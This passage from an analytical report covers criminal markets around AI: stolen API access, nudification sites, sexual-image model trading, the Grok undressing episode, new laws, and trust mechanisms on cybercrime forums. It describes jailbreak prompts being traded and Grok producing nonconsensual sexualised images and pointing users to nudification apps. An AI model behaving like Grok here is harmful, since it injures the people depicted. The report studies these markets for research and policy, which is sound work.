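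*Real Money, Fake Models* recommends repeating a test in at least three separate sessions and being suspicious if accuracy varies by more than 5%. Its main advice is to buy from the provider wherever possible. This is of little use to the people most likely to need a reseller, namely those the provider has banned and those in countries it does not serve.

### Who pays

| How the reseller gets access | Who pays for the usage | What limits the loss |
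|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | The key's owner, unless the provider cancels the bill | A spending cap, if the owner has set one |
| Hijacked cloud account | The account's owner, unless the cloud company cancels the bill | The account's allowance, which an intruder may try to raise |
| Free trials and startup credits | The company that gave the credit | The size of the credit and the number of accounts |
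| Shared subscription | The provider, if the use costs more than the fee | The subscription's usage limits |

The largest known bills have gone to the owners of stolen keys and hijacked accounts. Kirk mentions a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April 2026, and an organisation that owed nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

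Press accounts of Google's findings disagree about how fast such bills grow. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) gives more than $100,000 a day, while TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports companies running up $100,000 in minutes. Even at the slower rate, a victim could owe $1 million within ten days. These are cases that somebody noticed and reported, so they are weak evidence of the typical loss.

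John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that companies that have just adopted AI are especially exposed, because they expect their usage to jump and may not question a sudden increase. According to 凤凰网, he also argued that cheap access gives attackers an economic advantage over defenders, who need the same tools. This matters most for attacks that use many tokens, such as automated scanning of many targets, while a fraudster who needs a few phishing emails would save very little.

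Providers' losses are harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis got $8,000 worth of tokens, at list prices, from a $200 subscription, but producing them could cost Anthropic far less. Providers also don't lose a sale every time someone buys grey-market access, because some of those customers would never have paid full price.

Buyers lose money when they receive a weaker model or nothing at all, and they also expose their conversations to the reseller. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the service's operator can see every customer's prompts. A company's prompts could include its source code. Criminals who use a reseller to hide their plans from Anthropic reveal them to another criminal, and Anthropic may still receive the same text under a different name.

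An account's owner can do the most to limit the damage. Kirk recommends capping spending on each key and accepting keys only from known internet addresses. A working cap of $500 would have prevented the architect's $25,000 bill, though it would also have blocked legitimate use above that amount.

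## How models and services for sexual image abuse are traded

Some of Storm-2139's customers used stolen access to make sexual images of celebrities. Commercial "nudification" websites offer another way to make sexual images, using an ordinary photograph, and the first few are often free. Child sexual abuse offenders also use altered image models, but they exchange models and advice in closed communities, where status and membership seem to matter more than payment.

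### The nudification business

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites through ordinary search engines where visitors could upload a real person's picture and get a sexualised version. Together, the sites averaged 40.1 million visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. That figure overstates demand for sexual images because the list includes face-swapping and general editing sites that merely lack safeguards. Anyone who visited several sites was also probably counted more than once.

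The research company Graphika had counted 24 million visitors to 34 services in one month of 2023. The Institute takes the difference as a sign of growth, but it counted five times as many sites, with fewer visitors each on average. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) tracked ten leading sites and found that their visits rose only 4% in six months, to just over 10 million in October 2025.

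*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) summarises two academic studies of how the services present themselves. One looked at 20 websites and found that many were aimed at pictures of women. The other looked at 29 apps and concluded that their features, marketing and pricing encouraged people to make images without consent.

Some of the users are schoolchildren. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a count of nearly 90 schools and 600 students worldwide affected by fake sexual images. The Institute found that only two of the 163 sites accessible in Britain verified users' ages.

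Most sites give away one to five images, then sell credits at roughly 10 to 50 cents an image or subscriptions at $10 to $20 a month. Many display the names of mainstream payment companies, but those companies may not handle the money. When the Institute's researchers followed the payments on 28 of the busier sites, they found card options that led to cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a bank may see only a purchase of cryptocurrency. In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general asked the payment companies to cut these sellers off, but the companies would first have to identify them.

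Sellers also pay other people to find customers. One prominent service offers promoters up to 40% of what their referrals spend and claims to have paid out $2.6 million. If so, those customers spent at least $6.5 million. Patane, in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, could not verify the payout figure, and the service has a reason to exaggerate it because it is recruiting promoters.

Some evidence suggests that promoters stop when the rewards stop. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked mentions of nudification apps in six Reddit groups. Mentions of the leading app fell sharply in October 2025, when its operator gave itself the right to cancel rewards and remove credits. Later posts about it were mostly complaints about missing credits. The evidence covers only one app, but the timing suggests that much of the apparent enthusiasm for it came from people seeking rewards.

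Some of the promotion reaches almost nobody. Patane found about 45,000 accounts on X, probably automated, that had posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one service in 11 months. The posts he checked from the busiest accounts got little or no response. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) counted more than 25,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2025, although Meta had promised in June to crack down. Some of the later advertisements led to services that did not deliver the images, so scammers are evidently advertising too.

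Display advertising brought in 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites in the Institute's survey, social media 3.6%, links on other websites 16% and search engines 25%. More than half of the visits were direct, meaning that people typed the address, used a bookmark or came from somewhere the measuring company could not identify. Many of these visitors were probably returning customers, so stopping the advertisements would have little effect on existing users, though it might reduce the number of new ones.

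Apple and Google prohibit these apps in their stores, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could produce such images. Together they had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. These totals are probably a poor measure of abuse, because many people likely downloaded the apps for ordinary editing. The companies removed most of the apps. By June the Institute no longer found apps in its searches that openly advertised the function, but general editing apps that people can misuse are harder to identify.

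Apple and Google also earn money from the business indirectly. The Institute found at least 36 bots that make the images inside a messaging app, typically from about $1 each. Many accept the app's own currency, which users buy through the two companies' app stores.

There are fewer operators than websites. Shared icons, contact addresses and servers linked many of the 28 sites that the Institute examined closely to other sites that apparently had the same owners. The researchers could identify 14 companies across the whole survey, and none was simply registered in one country with transparent ownership. The sites also depend on a few suppliers. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for millions of customers, served 104 of the 181 sites. It could disrupt much of the business at once, but the Institute expects that operators would quickly move to other suppliers.

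### Models made to depict real people

People can avoid the websites by running an image model on their own computers. A base model may not be able to depict a particular person accurately, so hobbyists train small add-ons that reproduce one person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, used the public descriptions of models on two large hosting sites to count almost 35,000 that depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. These had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

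Many, but not all, of the descriptions indicated that the models were for sexual images, and download counts do not show what people made. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 such add-ons on the site that hosted most of Hawkins's examples. The two counts must overlap heavily, so they confirm each other, but adding them would count many add-ons twice. The site banned models of real people in 2025. Ding and colleagues report that users then copied more than 5,000 of them to another host, much as people mirror uncensored language models.

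People also ask strangers on open message boards to make the images for them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 sexual fakes on one board. They found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research, and call this a significant shift. Some of the difference may come from where researchers looked. The earlier studies covered specialised platforms and model collections, and some communities allow only famous subjects, including a large forum that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) describe in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*.

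The board depends on a small group of producers, the busiest of whom made 780 of the items. Some advertise paid work, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found producers who said they worked for the community's approval. Other members address them with admiring titles. Some requesters wanted to humiliate a woman they knew, and one hoped to get a teacher fired.

### Closed communities of child abuse offenders

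The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, has legal permission to examine such material. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 altered models on offer on one dark-web forum (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Some reproduced the likeness of known victims, so offenders can use records of past abuse to produce new material indefinitely. The files are small enough to share easily and, as with other downloaded models, nobody can withdraw the copies.

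The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its report *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is so large mostly because there were only 13 videos the year before. If the total includes all of those videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, so the main change was a move from images to video. These figures count what analysts found and assessed, not everything that offenders made.

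A study by IPPPRI, Anglia Ruskin University's policing institute, gives a better view of what members say to one another. In January 2024, the institute searched a text-only database of dark-web forum posts. The search returned 19,951 keyword matches in posts from 2023, according to WeProtect's *AI-produced child sexual abuse material*, but this figure doesn't measure how many people were involved or how many models they exchanged.

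The BBC's *Growing demand on the dark web for AI abuse images* reported that members were teaching themselves from guides and videos they found online, then advising one another, so some of the knowledge came from outside the closed forums. It also reported growing demand. A single year of posts is a short period for judging a trend, but the charity's later counts are consistent with growth.

The researchers wrote in Policing Insight that members called those who made the material "artists". This suggests that producers gain status from it, but does not prove that status is their motive. There are also practical reasons not to charge, since a buyer can copy a model as easily as a jailbreak prompt, and a payment may leave a record that helps the police. Some of the trade still seems to involve money, as the Internet Watch Foundation lists commercialisation among recent developments.

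Payment companies and app stores can put pressure on a nudification site because it needs customers, but they have little power over people who give models away to other community members.

### What Grok changed

In December 2025 xAI introduced image editing in Grok, which people on X can use by tagging the chatbot in a public reply. According to Fontana and colleagues, someone who wanted to make and spread a sexual fake previously had to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the result privately and post it elsewhere. On X the picture was often already there, and Grok posted the result in the same conversation. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* reported that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour and was free, unlike the usual apps.

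Nudification sites can charge because mainstream products normally block the same requests. When a mainstream product fulfills them for free, specialist sites have little left to sell except privacy and fewer limits. The safeguards on one product with millions of users then matter more than the number of specialist sites.

However, I found no sign that the specialists lost much business. The ten busiest sites the Institute examined had 161 million visits between December and February, which included the height of the Grok episode, though that total could hide a temporary dip in January. Grok may even have sent them customers. Patane saw people on X ask Grok which app had made an image, and it named services and linked to them. But when the Institute's researchers asked six chatbots, including Grok, for a list of such services, all six refused.

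On 9 January 2026 X restricted the feature to paying subscribers, but Ding and colleagues note that non-subscribers could still use it through Grok's website and app. Further safeguards followed on 14 January. Requests to alter women's appearance fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue concluded that Grok seemed to have stopped complying.

Fontana and colleagues found that it had not. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people that a user had asked for. One researcher checked all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those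 cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

The true share could be higher, because the researchers could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, and X's moderators may have removed some of those images for being abusive. But judgments about what counts as intimate vary, and only one person made the final check.

Nine of the 839 accounts responsible for the abuse produced a fifth of the confirmed cases. X could have stopped those cases by banning the nine accounts, though their owners might have opened new ones.

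A mainstream company is also easier to pressure than an anonymous website. The European Commission opened an investigation into X in early 2026, and NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's ban on nudification took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reports that the ban comes from Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July.

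*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the AI Act's new provisions, which prohibit selling, providing or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

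The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban agreed in May covers specialist services and also systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use. A general chatbot with weak safeguards could therefore break the law. The fines are likely to worry a company like xAI more than an operator nobody can identify.

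Britain relies more on criminal offences. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime there to create, or ask someone else to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. According to the government's summary, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds offences of making, adapting, supplying or offering a nudification tool. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) notes that the new offences apply to companies as well as individuals.

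For AI tools made to produce child sexual abuse images, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also criminalises possession. This fits the way offenders exchange models, because the police would not have to prove that anyone sold or used one. However, an August 2026 copy of the Act still marked the section for England and Wales as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes two further measures aimed at the communities. One extends an existing offence of possessing abuse manuals to cover guidance on AI-generated images. The other creates an offence for moderators and administrators who intend to facilitate child sexual abuse. Ministers can also authorise organisations to possess the tools so they can test what models can do.

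According to the Internet Watch Foundation, no US federal law explicitly criminalised these image-generating tools in March 2026, although using AI to produce abuse images of a real child was already illegal. EU lawmakers were still negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute such models.

US federal law on sexual images of adults mainly targets publication. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and, since 19 May 2026, requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission wrote to 12 nudification websites that month. The FTC complained that the sites gave victims no way to request removal, but did not object to them making the images.

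State laws have similar gaps. Ding and colleagues found that only five of the 63 they read explicitly targeted technology companies. Minnesota has since passed a law against offering nudification services. San Francisco's city attorney has sued operators without waiting for a specific ban. Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* reported that the case had led to two settlements and shut down 11 websites in California.

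## How anonymous traders establish trust

A buyer who pays for a criminal chatbot and receives nothing cannot take the seller to court, nor can a seller sue a customer who copies a jailbreak and gives it away. Buyers and sellers usually know each other only by nicknames, which they can abandon at any time, and buyers often can't tell whether a product works until after they have paid.

*You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) uses two terms from economics for these problems. Adverse selection is the buyer's difficulty in choosing a good product before the deal. Moral hazard is the risk that one side breaks the agreement during the deal because it expects no penalty. A chatbot customer faces adverse selection when choosing among ten sellers who all promise their own unrestricted model, and moral hazard after paying one of them.

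### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how this kind of uncertainty can destroy a market, using the example of second-hand cars. Buyers can't tell a sound car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they offer a price that reflects the average. That is too little for the owners of sound cars, so some decide not to sell. The average car on offer gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners of sound cars withdraw.

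Suppose a working criminal chatbot is worth $100 to a buyer and a fake is worth nothing. An honest seller spends $40 to provide the service, while a ripper, who sells fakes, spends nothing. If buyers know what share of offers are real but not which ones, they will sensibly pay at most $100 multiplied by that share.

| Share of offers that are real | Most a buyer will pay | Honest seller's profit | Ripper's profit |
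|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $80 | $40 | $80 |
| 60% | $60 | $20 | $60 |
| 40% | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| 30% | $30 | A loss of $10 | $30 |

Honest sellers leave once fewer than 40% of the offers are real. Only fakes then remain, and buyers who realise this will pay nothing. Rippers earn $40 more per sale than honest sellers at every price, so they have good reason to keep joining until buyers stop paying. In practice, buyers don't know what share of the offers is real, and beginners probably overestimate it. A steady supply of beginners could therefore keep a market of fakes going after better-informed buyers have left.

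In 2009, Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio applied Akerlof's argument to cybercrime in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*. They first show that a market can fail even without fakes. Suppose the goods in a market are worth between $0 and $100 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $60, only owners who value their goods at $60 or less will sell. The average item on offer is then worth $30 to its owner and $45 to a buyer, so nobody pays $60. The same happens at any other price, so no one trades, even though every item has a willing buyer.

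Herley and Florêncio also studied chat channels where sellers asked between 50 cents and $12 for a stolen credit card number, although the typical fraud victim lost $350. They suggested that prices were so low because buyers were allowing for the risk of rippers, who sell fakes. If banks stop 90% of attempted fraud, a genuine card is worth $35 on average, which is ten times a price of $3.50. A buyer who only wants to double the money can therefore tolerate four fakes for every genuine card. At that ratio, if buyers spent $3,500 on 1,000 cards, rippers would receive $2,800 and honest sellers $700.

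The figure of 80% fakes is an illustration, not a measurement. It would fall to 60% if the calculation assumed that banks stopped 95% of fraud. None of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a completed sale.

Herley and Florêncio call what traders lose to cheats, known as "rippers", a "ripper tax". They argue that criminals can avoid it by dealing repeatedly with partners who have delivered before. That would produce two tiers. Organised groups would make most of the money out of sight, while the open channels would be left to newcomers, rippers and people selling things they can't use themselves. Much of the visible trade in criminal chatbots looks like the lower tier. Lin and colleagues, for instance, paid for three of the best-known chatbots of 2023 and received nothing.

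### Reputation and vouching

Forums offer more protection than those chat channels did. Campobasso and colleagues summarise work by the sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus, who identified three problems criminals face online: establishing who someone is, judging what they can do, and enforcing agreements without the law. Lusthaus and Diego Gambetta, who studies how criminals communicate, also observe that a sign of trustworthiness is most believable when it takes time, effort or money to produce. By that standard, a five-year-old account is more convincing than a promise in an advertisement, which is worth very little.

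The most recent detailed evidence on these protections comes from the trade in crypters, tools that disguise malware so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) examined 491 threads about crypters from January 2020 to August 2025 on a large Russian-language forum. Like a jailbreak, a crypter stops working when defenders learn to spot it, so customers depend on the seller to keep renewing it.

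Members of that forum vote for or against one another, and each member's score is the sum of the votes. Buyers openly refuse to deal with sellers who have no score, and sellers with high scores can charge more. Other forums combine several measures. Trend Micro's *Your Word Is Your Bond* describes ranks based on an account's age, activity, reputation and how much money its owner can put up to cover problems.

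Sellers can manipulate their reputation scores by creating extra accounts and voting for themselves. ReliaQuest's *Why Do Users Get Banned from Cybercriminal Forums* describes users who inflate their scores with posts that say only "thanks" or "cool", and one who copied a respected member's name and added a "1". Herley and Florêncio point out that rippers (scammers) can also profit from slandering honest sellers, because their own lack of a good reputation matters less when nobody else has one. Some forums accept feedback only after a trade, which makes false votes more expensive.

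It is unclear how well a member's reputation score reflects their standing. Jeannot and colleagues mapped which members took part in the same threads and concluded that reputation is tied more closely to being a go-between than to having many contacts. But the rank correlation, the statistic they prefer, is lower for go-betweens (0.145) than for contacts (0.245). Their conclusion is supported only by a statistic that a few extreme accounts can dominate. Both rank correlations are weak, and scores were available only for members who had started a thread.

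New traders need a reputation before anyone will deal with them, but they can only earn one by trading. Researchers call this a cold-start problem. Vu, Hughes and colleagues found in *Turning Up the Dial* (2020) that newcomers to HackForums, a large English-language forum, got round it by making small currency exchanges first.

Newcomers can also ask an established member to vouch for them, and that member risks some of their own reputation if the newcomer cheats. Crypter sellers often get these recommendations by giving the product away. One offered three free uses to the first people with a reputation score of at least 15 who got in touch. These reviewers had something to lose by praising a fake, but their praise is weaker evidence than a paying customer's because they got the product free.

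### Escrow and arbitration

Escrow reduces the buyer's need to trust the seller because a third party, whom forum members call a guarantor, holds the money. The security company LevelBlue reports that the guarantor usually keeps a percentage and that well-known members tend to trade without a guarantor, staking their reputations instead.

On the forum that Jeannot and colleagues studied, members are expected to use guarantors, and buyers publicly scold sellers who avoid them. Moderators close suspicious sellers' threads and demand a deposit of $500 to $1,800 before reopening them. If the forum keeps the deposit of anyone it catches cheating, a scammer who charges $70 for a fake would have to cheat eight buyers to recover $500, or 26 to recover $1,800. An honest seller loses only the use of the money while it is on deposit.

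Escrow works best when a buyer can quickly check the product. A guarantor can confirm that a chatbot answers forbidden questions on the day of the sale, but not that it will still answer them in three weeks. Guarantors can also be tempted to steal. Campobasso and colleagues describe a seller who offered supposed government spyware on two forums at an eight-figure price. The seller had paid no deposit, and a senior member doubted that even the most honest guarantor could resist $50 million. On the second forum, the seller wanted part of the money paid directly to him, and moderators banned him.

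A market's administrators can cheat all of its users at once. Hilt and Fuentes report in *Bridging Divides, Transcending Borders* that the administrators of Incognito, a dark-web market, carried out an exit scam (closing down and keeping customers' money) in March 2024. They then threatened to publish details of 557,000 orders unless users paid them. They demanded more from higher-ranked sellers, from $100 at the lowest level to as much as $20,000 at the highest, so the sellers who had worked hardest to build a reputation had the most to pay.

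When a deal goes wrong, the injured party can submit evidence to the forum and ask for arbitration. The other side responds, and a moderator or administrator decides. The loser may get a lower score or a ban. Arbitration is only useful if the judge is impartial, and administrators who sell their own products have a reason to rule against competitors.

Campobasso and colleagues tried to find out which of these protections matter to serious sellers. They searched 23 forums for 836 nicknames of people arrested or charged over cybercrime between 2011 and 2021. On nine forums, they found at least one of these people trading in the goods or services that had led to the case. They then compared these nine forums with the other 14 on 28 features.

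Seven of the nine forums had a working arbitration system, compared with eight of the 14 in the other group. The only single feature that clearly distinguished the two groups was a neutral mediator, meaning administrators who did not trade on their own forum. *Where is Dmitry going?* (2024) takes this as a sign that sellers of serious criminal goods choose forums partly for their protections. That is plausible, but the researchers tested about two dozen features with a lenient significance threshold, so chance could have produced this result. They also recorded the features in 2022 and 2023, years after many of the sellers had chosen where to trade.

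### Recorded contracts

Until 2018, researchers could see what people advertised on forums but very little of what they bought. *An analysis of underground forums* (Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) mapped who befriended, messaged and replied to whom on six forums, but its data did not include transactions.

HackForums offered no official escrow. In June 2018 it introduced a system of recorded contracts, which became compulsory for all deals in March 2019. One member proposes a contract and the other has 72 hours to accept. When both have done their part, they mark the contract as complete and rate each other. Either member can open a dispute. Vu and colleagues analysed all 188,236 contracts from the first two years.

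Only 43% of the contracts were completed, with a rate of 70% for currency exchanges and 33% for sales. Members disputed 1.1% of all contracts, while another 40% ended as incomplete. Some of those buyers and sellers may have changed their minds or finished the deal without recording it. Others may have lost money and not complained. The dispute rate is therefore a poor estimate of the true rate of cheating, which is unknown.

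Members could make a contract's terms public or keep them private, and they kept 88% private. Public contracts were completed more often, at 57% compared with 42% for private ones. The real gap may be wider, because a dispute automatically made a contract public. Without the 2,117 disputed contracts, the completion rate for public ones would be about 63%. Members who already intended to deliver may have been more willing to make their terms public, so publicity did not necessarily make people more honest.

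It is hard to tell whether compulsory contracts reduced cheating, since there are no comparable records from before 2018. In the first month of the new rule, the number of contracts rose by 172%, but the number completed rose by only 73%. Within a few months, about 5% of users were taking part in around 70% of transactions, according to the University of Cambridge, where the researchers work. A visible record helps people who already have a good one, so newcomers may have found it even harder to compete.

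### Samples, guarantees and bans

A free sample is the most direct answer to adverse selection, and it suits chatbots well because a customer can type in a request that ChatGPT refused and see the response. Several sellers offer one, including MessiahGPT, which allows 50 free questions. But chatting with a model can't reveal every fake feature, such as the leaked chatbot's fictitious port scanner. A seller could also run the free trial on a better model than paying customers get.

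Screenshots are much weaker evidence because anyone can edit them. Herley and Florêncio mention a seller who used a screenshot to prove the balance of a stolen bank account.

Some forums test products themselves. LevelBlue advises that a new seller should first contact the administrator of the relevant section, who will try the product. This could help someone selling a jailbreak prompt, because one trusted person would read it instead of every potential buyer. The seller would still have to trust the administrator not to copy it.

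Guarantees cover the period after the sale. Sellers of crypters, which disguise malware, typically promise that antivirus programs won't detect their work for three to seven days, and redo it for free if it is detected sooner. A jailbreak seller who replaces blocked prompts offers a similar guarantee. Scammers can make the same promises, so a guarantee is most useful when the seller also has a deposit or a long record.

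Banned rippers can return under another name, but an entry fee makes this more expensive. The forum in the crypter study charges $200 to register, so a banned ripper selling fakes for $70 would need three more victims to cover the fee for a new account.

Even with these protections, experienced members of that forum estimated that most crypter sellers were scammers or did substandard work. Their estimate is an opinion rather than a count, and established sellers have a reason to spread it. One-time buyers seem to suffer most because they have no regular supplier.

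### Five levels of access

Traders can also protect themselves by controlling who gets in. The trade has roughly five levels, each harder to enter than the one before.

| Level | What a trader gains | Cost of entry | Who stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public channel | The largest audience, free goods and other people's opinions | Nothing | Almost nobody |
| Registered forum | A history that others can check, ratings and sometimes recorded contracts | An account, and the time to build a record | People who want to trade at once without a record |
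| Paid or vetted forum, or section of one | Guarantors, arbitration and sellers who have paid deposits | About $10 to $500, or an interview | Casual visitors and the least committed rippers |
| Invitation-only group | Partners whom somebody already knows | A member's recommendation | Strangers, including most researchers |
| Private custom work | An exclusive product and direct contact with its maker | A high price and a willing partner | Everyone the two sides have not chosen |

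Hilt and Fuentes found that sellers on English-language forums used to publish full descriptions and prices but now often ask buyers to join a Telegram channel. Sellers rely on the forum for their reputation and keep payment details out of public view. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) studied a large dark-web discussion forum that hosts no sales. Its members discuss fraud and the markets where they trade, so a beginner can learn which sellers to avoid before spending any money.

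Payment and vetting keep out fewer people than the forums' reputations suggest. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) lists the forum from the crypter study among elite communities that require an invitation or rigorous vetting, but Jeannot's team got in by paying the $200 fee. Another forum interviewed Campobasso and colleagues about their knowledge of security testing and their reasons for joining, and accepted them after they gave vague answers about commercial opportunities. These barriers are probably more of an obstacle to a teenager with no money than to the police.

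Invitations are hard to obtain because they depend on relationships. Herley and Florêncio argue that an established group has little reason to share profits with someone whose skills are easy to find elsewhere, so most newcomers are never invited. Members may distrust one another even after being invited. A 2017 study by Dupont, Côté and others examined Darkode, an invitation-only forum that police had closed. It found that members remained suspicious and often accused one another, despite a demanding admission process.

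Exclusive forums also collect sensitive information about their members in one place. Intruders broke into several Russian-language crime forums in early 2021, and Krebs on Security (2021) reported that members suspected a spy agency and worried that the loss of trust would hurt business.

### Security or customers

Barriers that keep out investigators also deter customers. Suppose, for illustration, that each new customer has a 1% chance of being a researcher, a police officer or a provider's investigator. A seller with ten customers would have about a 10% chance of admitting at least one. A seller with 200, the number that both WormGPT and the leaked chatbot reportedly had, would have an 87% chance. Screening that cut the risk to 0.1% per customer would lower that chance to 18%, but few people will agree to an interview to buy a $20 subscription.

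Sellers of cheap products need many customers, so they have to sell in open venues and accept that investigators will probably be among the buyers. A seller who earns thousands of dollars from each customer can afford to turn most people away.

The comparison of 23 forums gives this some support. The nine where convicted sellers had traded were older on average and had fewer posts. Three of the nine charged for registration, compared with one of the other 14. But most of the nine had free registration, and Campobasso and colleagues acknowledge that loosely regulated forums can thrive. Sellers may also move to closed groups for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as police action.

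### Where AI goods fit

Researchers have seen AI goods at several of these levels, but nobody has measured where each kind sells best. The middle column below is inferred from how easily buyers can test and copy the goods.

| Goods | Level that seems to suit them (inference) | Where researchers have seen them (observation) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | Public channels; small closed groups for new ones | Reddit, Discord and prompt websites, and also vetted forums |
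| Chatbot subscriptions | Registered forums, with delivery through Telegram or a website | Open and vetted forums, Telegram, ordinary websites and dark-web markets |
| Uncensored models | Public hosting sites | Hugging Face and sites that mirror it |
| Stolen accounts | Paid forums with guarantors | Open and paid forums, and dark-web markets |
| Custom models and set-up work | Private deals | Advertisements on open and paid forums, but not the deals themselves |

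A buyer can't judge a jailbreak prompt without trying it, and can copy it after reading it. Unless the seller hides the prompt inside a chatbot or charges for replacements, it makes more sense to give it away to build a reputation. Even experienced criminals give prompts away. Dupont and colleagues, who read 163 forum threads about AI from January to July 2025, found people posting complete jailbreak prompts on a forum they class as elite. A few buyers are still willing to pay, including one on another vetted forum who offered money for a Claude jailbreak. Another member replied that Claude's developers had recently been offering $15,000 to $20,000 for one.

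A closed group may be a better place to share a new jailbreak, because the provider is less likely to hear about it. This seems to be why the Discord posters asked others in 2023 not to spread their prompts.

A subscription lets the seller keep control of the product and cut off anyone who stops paying. Monthly payment also protects the buyer, who can lose at most one month's fee and can leave if the service gets worse. Both sides have some reason to behave well as long as they expect the arrangement to continue.

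A buyer who pays monthly can stop if the service fails. A lifetime licence removes that protection, and once it is sold, the seller has the expense of running the service but no further income from that customer. Hilt and Fuentes list DarkBARD at $100 a month or $1,000 for life, and EscapeGPT at $64 a month or $1,199 for life, though they did not know whether either worked as advertised. The lifetime licence saves the buyer money only if DarkBARD lasts more than ten months or EscapeGPT lasts at least 19. The original WormGPT was on sale for about two months.

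Buyers also have few reviews to consult. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products across 50 threads, but 21 of them came up only once or twice. Some members dismissed well-known products as scams, and others feared that a service might be a police trap. A seller whose brand gets a bad name can easily launch a new one, so a product's reputation may not last long enough to be useful.

Uncensored models require the least trust between buyer and seller because people can download them for free and test them on their own computers. Comments and download counts on a public site probably serve much the same purpose as a reputation score, although they don't prove that a file is safe to run.

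Stolen accounts are much closer to the credit cards that Herley and Florêncio described. A buyer can log in within minutes, so a guarantor can confirm delivery. But the seller may have sold the same login to several people, and a buyer who changes the password to lock them out could alert the owner. In June 2025, Dupont and colleagues found Google accounts on sale for $80 each on a paid forum, including an AI subscription that normally costs $250 a month. Escrow would protect the buyer if the login didn't work on delivery, but not if it stopped working the following week.

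Custom work depends most on trust, because the buyer may have to explain a criminal plan to the person building the tool. One forum member also warned that the seller of an AI system for scam calls could add a hidden feature that sent every stolen password to himself. Some buyers seek protection through escrow, including one who posted on an open forum offering $120 an hour for help setting up a model for illegal questions.

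A more developed market for custom AI work might look like the crypter trade. Some criminals there had given up on shared services, which they considered slow, unstable or too widely used, and advertised for a full-time developer to work only for them. They offered $5,000 to $15,000 a month, and a few were willing to put the first month's salary in escrow.

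## What buyers and learners get

A buyer who avoids scammers and gets a working model still has to use it to commit a crime, and people who study the trade disagree about how much AI helps. Academics who read the forums find that beginners struggle and experienced members save some time. Anthropic and Google, which can see how people use their models, describe criminals who use AI to break into organisations within hours.

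### Lessons and hired help

Beginners on cybercrime forums have long learned from tutorials and one another, and they are learning about AI the same way. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which covers posts up to April 2026, reports that new channels about AI appear continually. Members ask for help with everything from basic setup to using a model in an attack, and self-described experienced users share collections of prompts and lessons from their own experiments. One seller of AI tools held competitions and offered $50 for programs that members built and shared. Experienced criminals also wanted somewhere to learn. Dupont and colleagues found that members of a vetted forum asked for an AI section in March 2025. One member complained that they were "lagging behind", and the forum opened the section.

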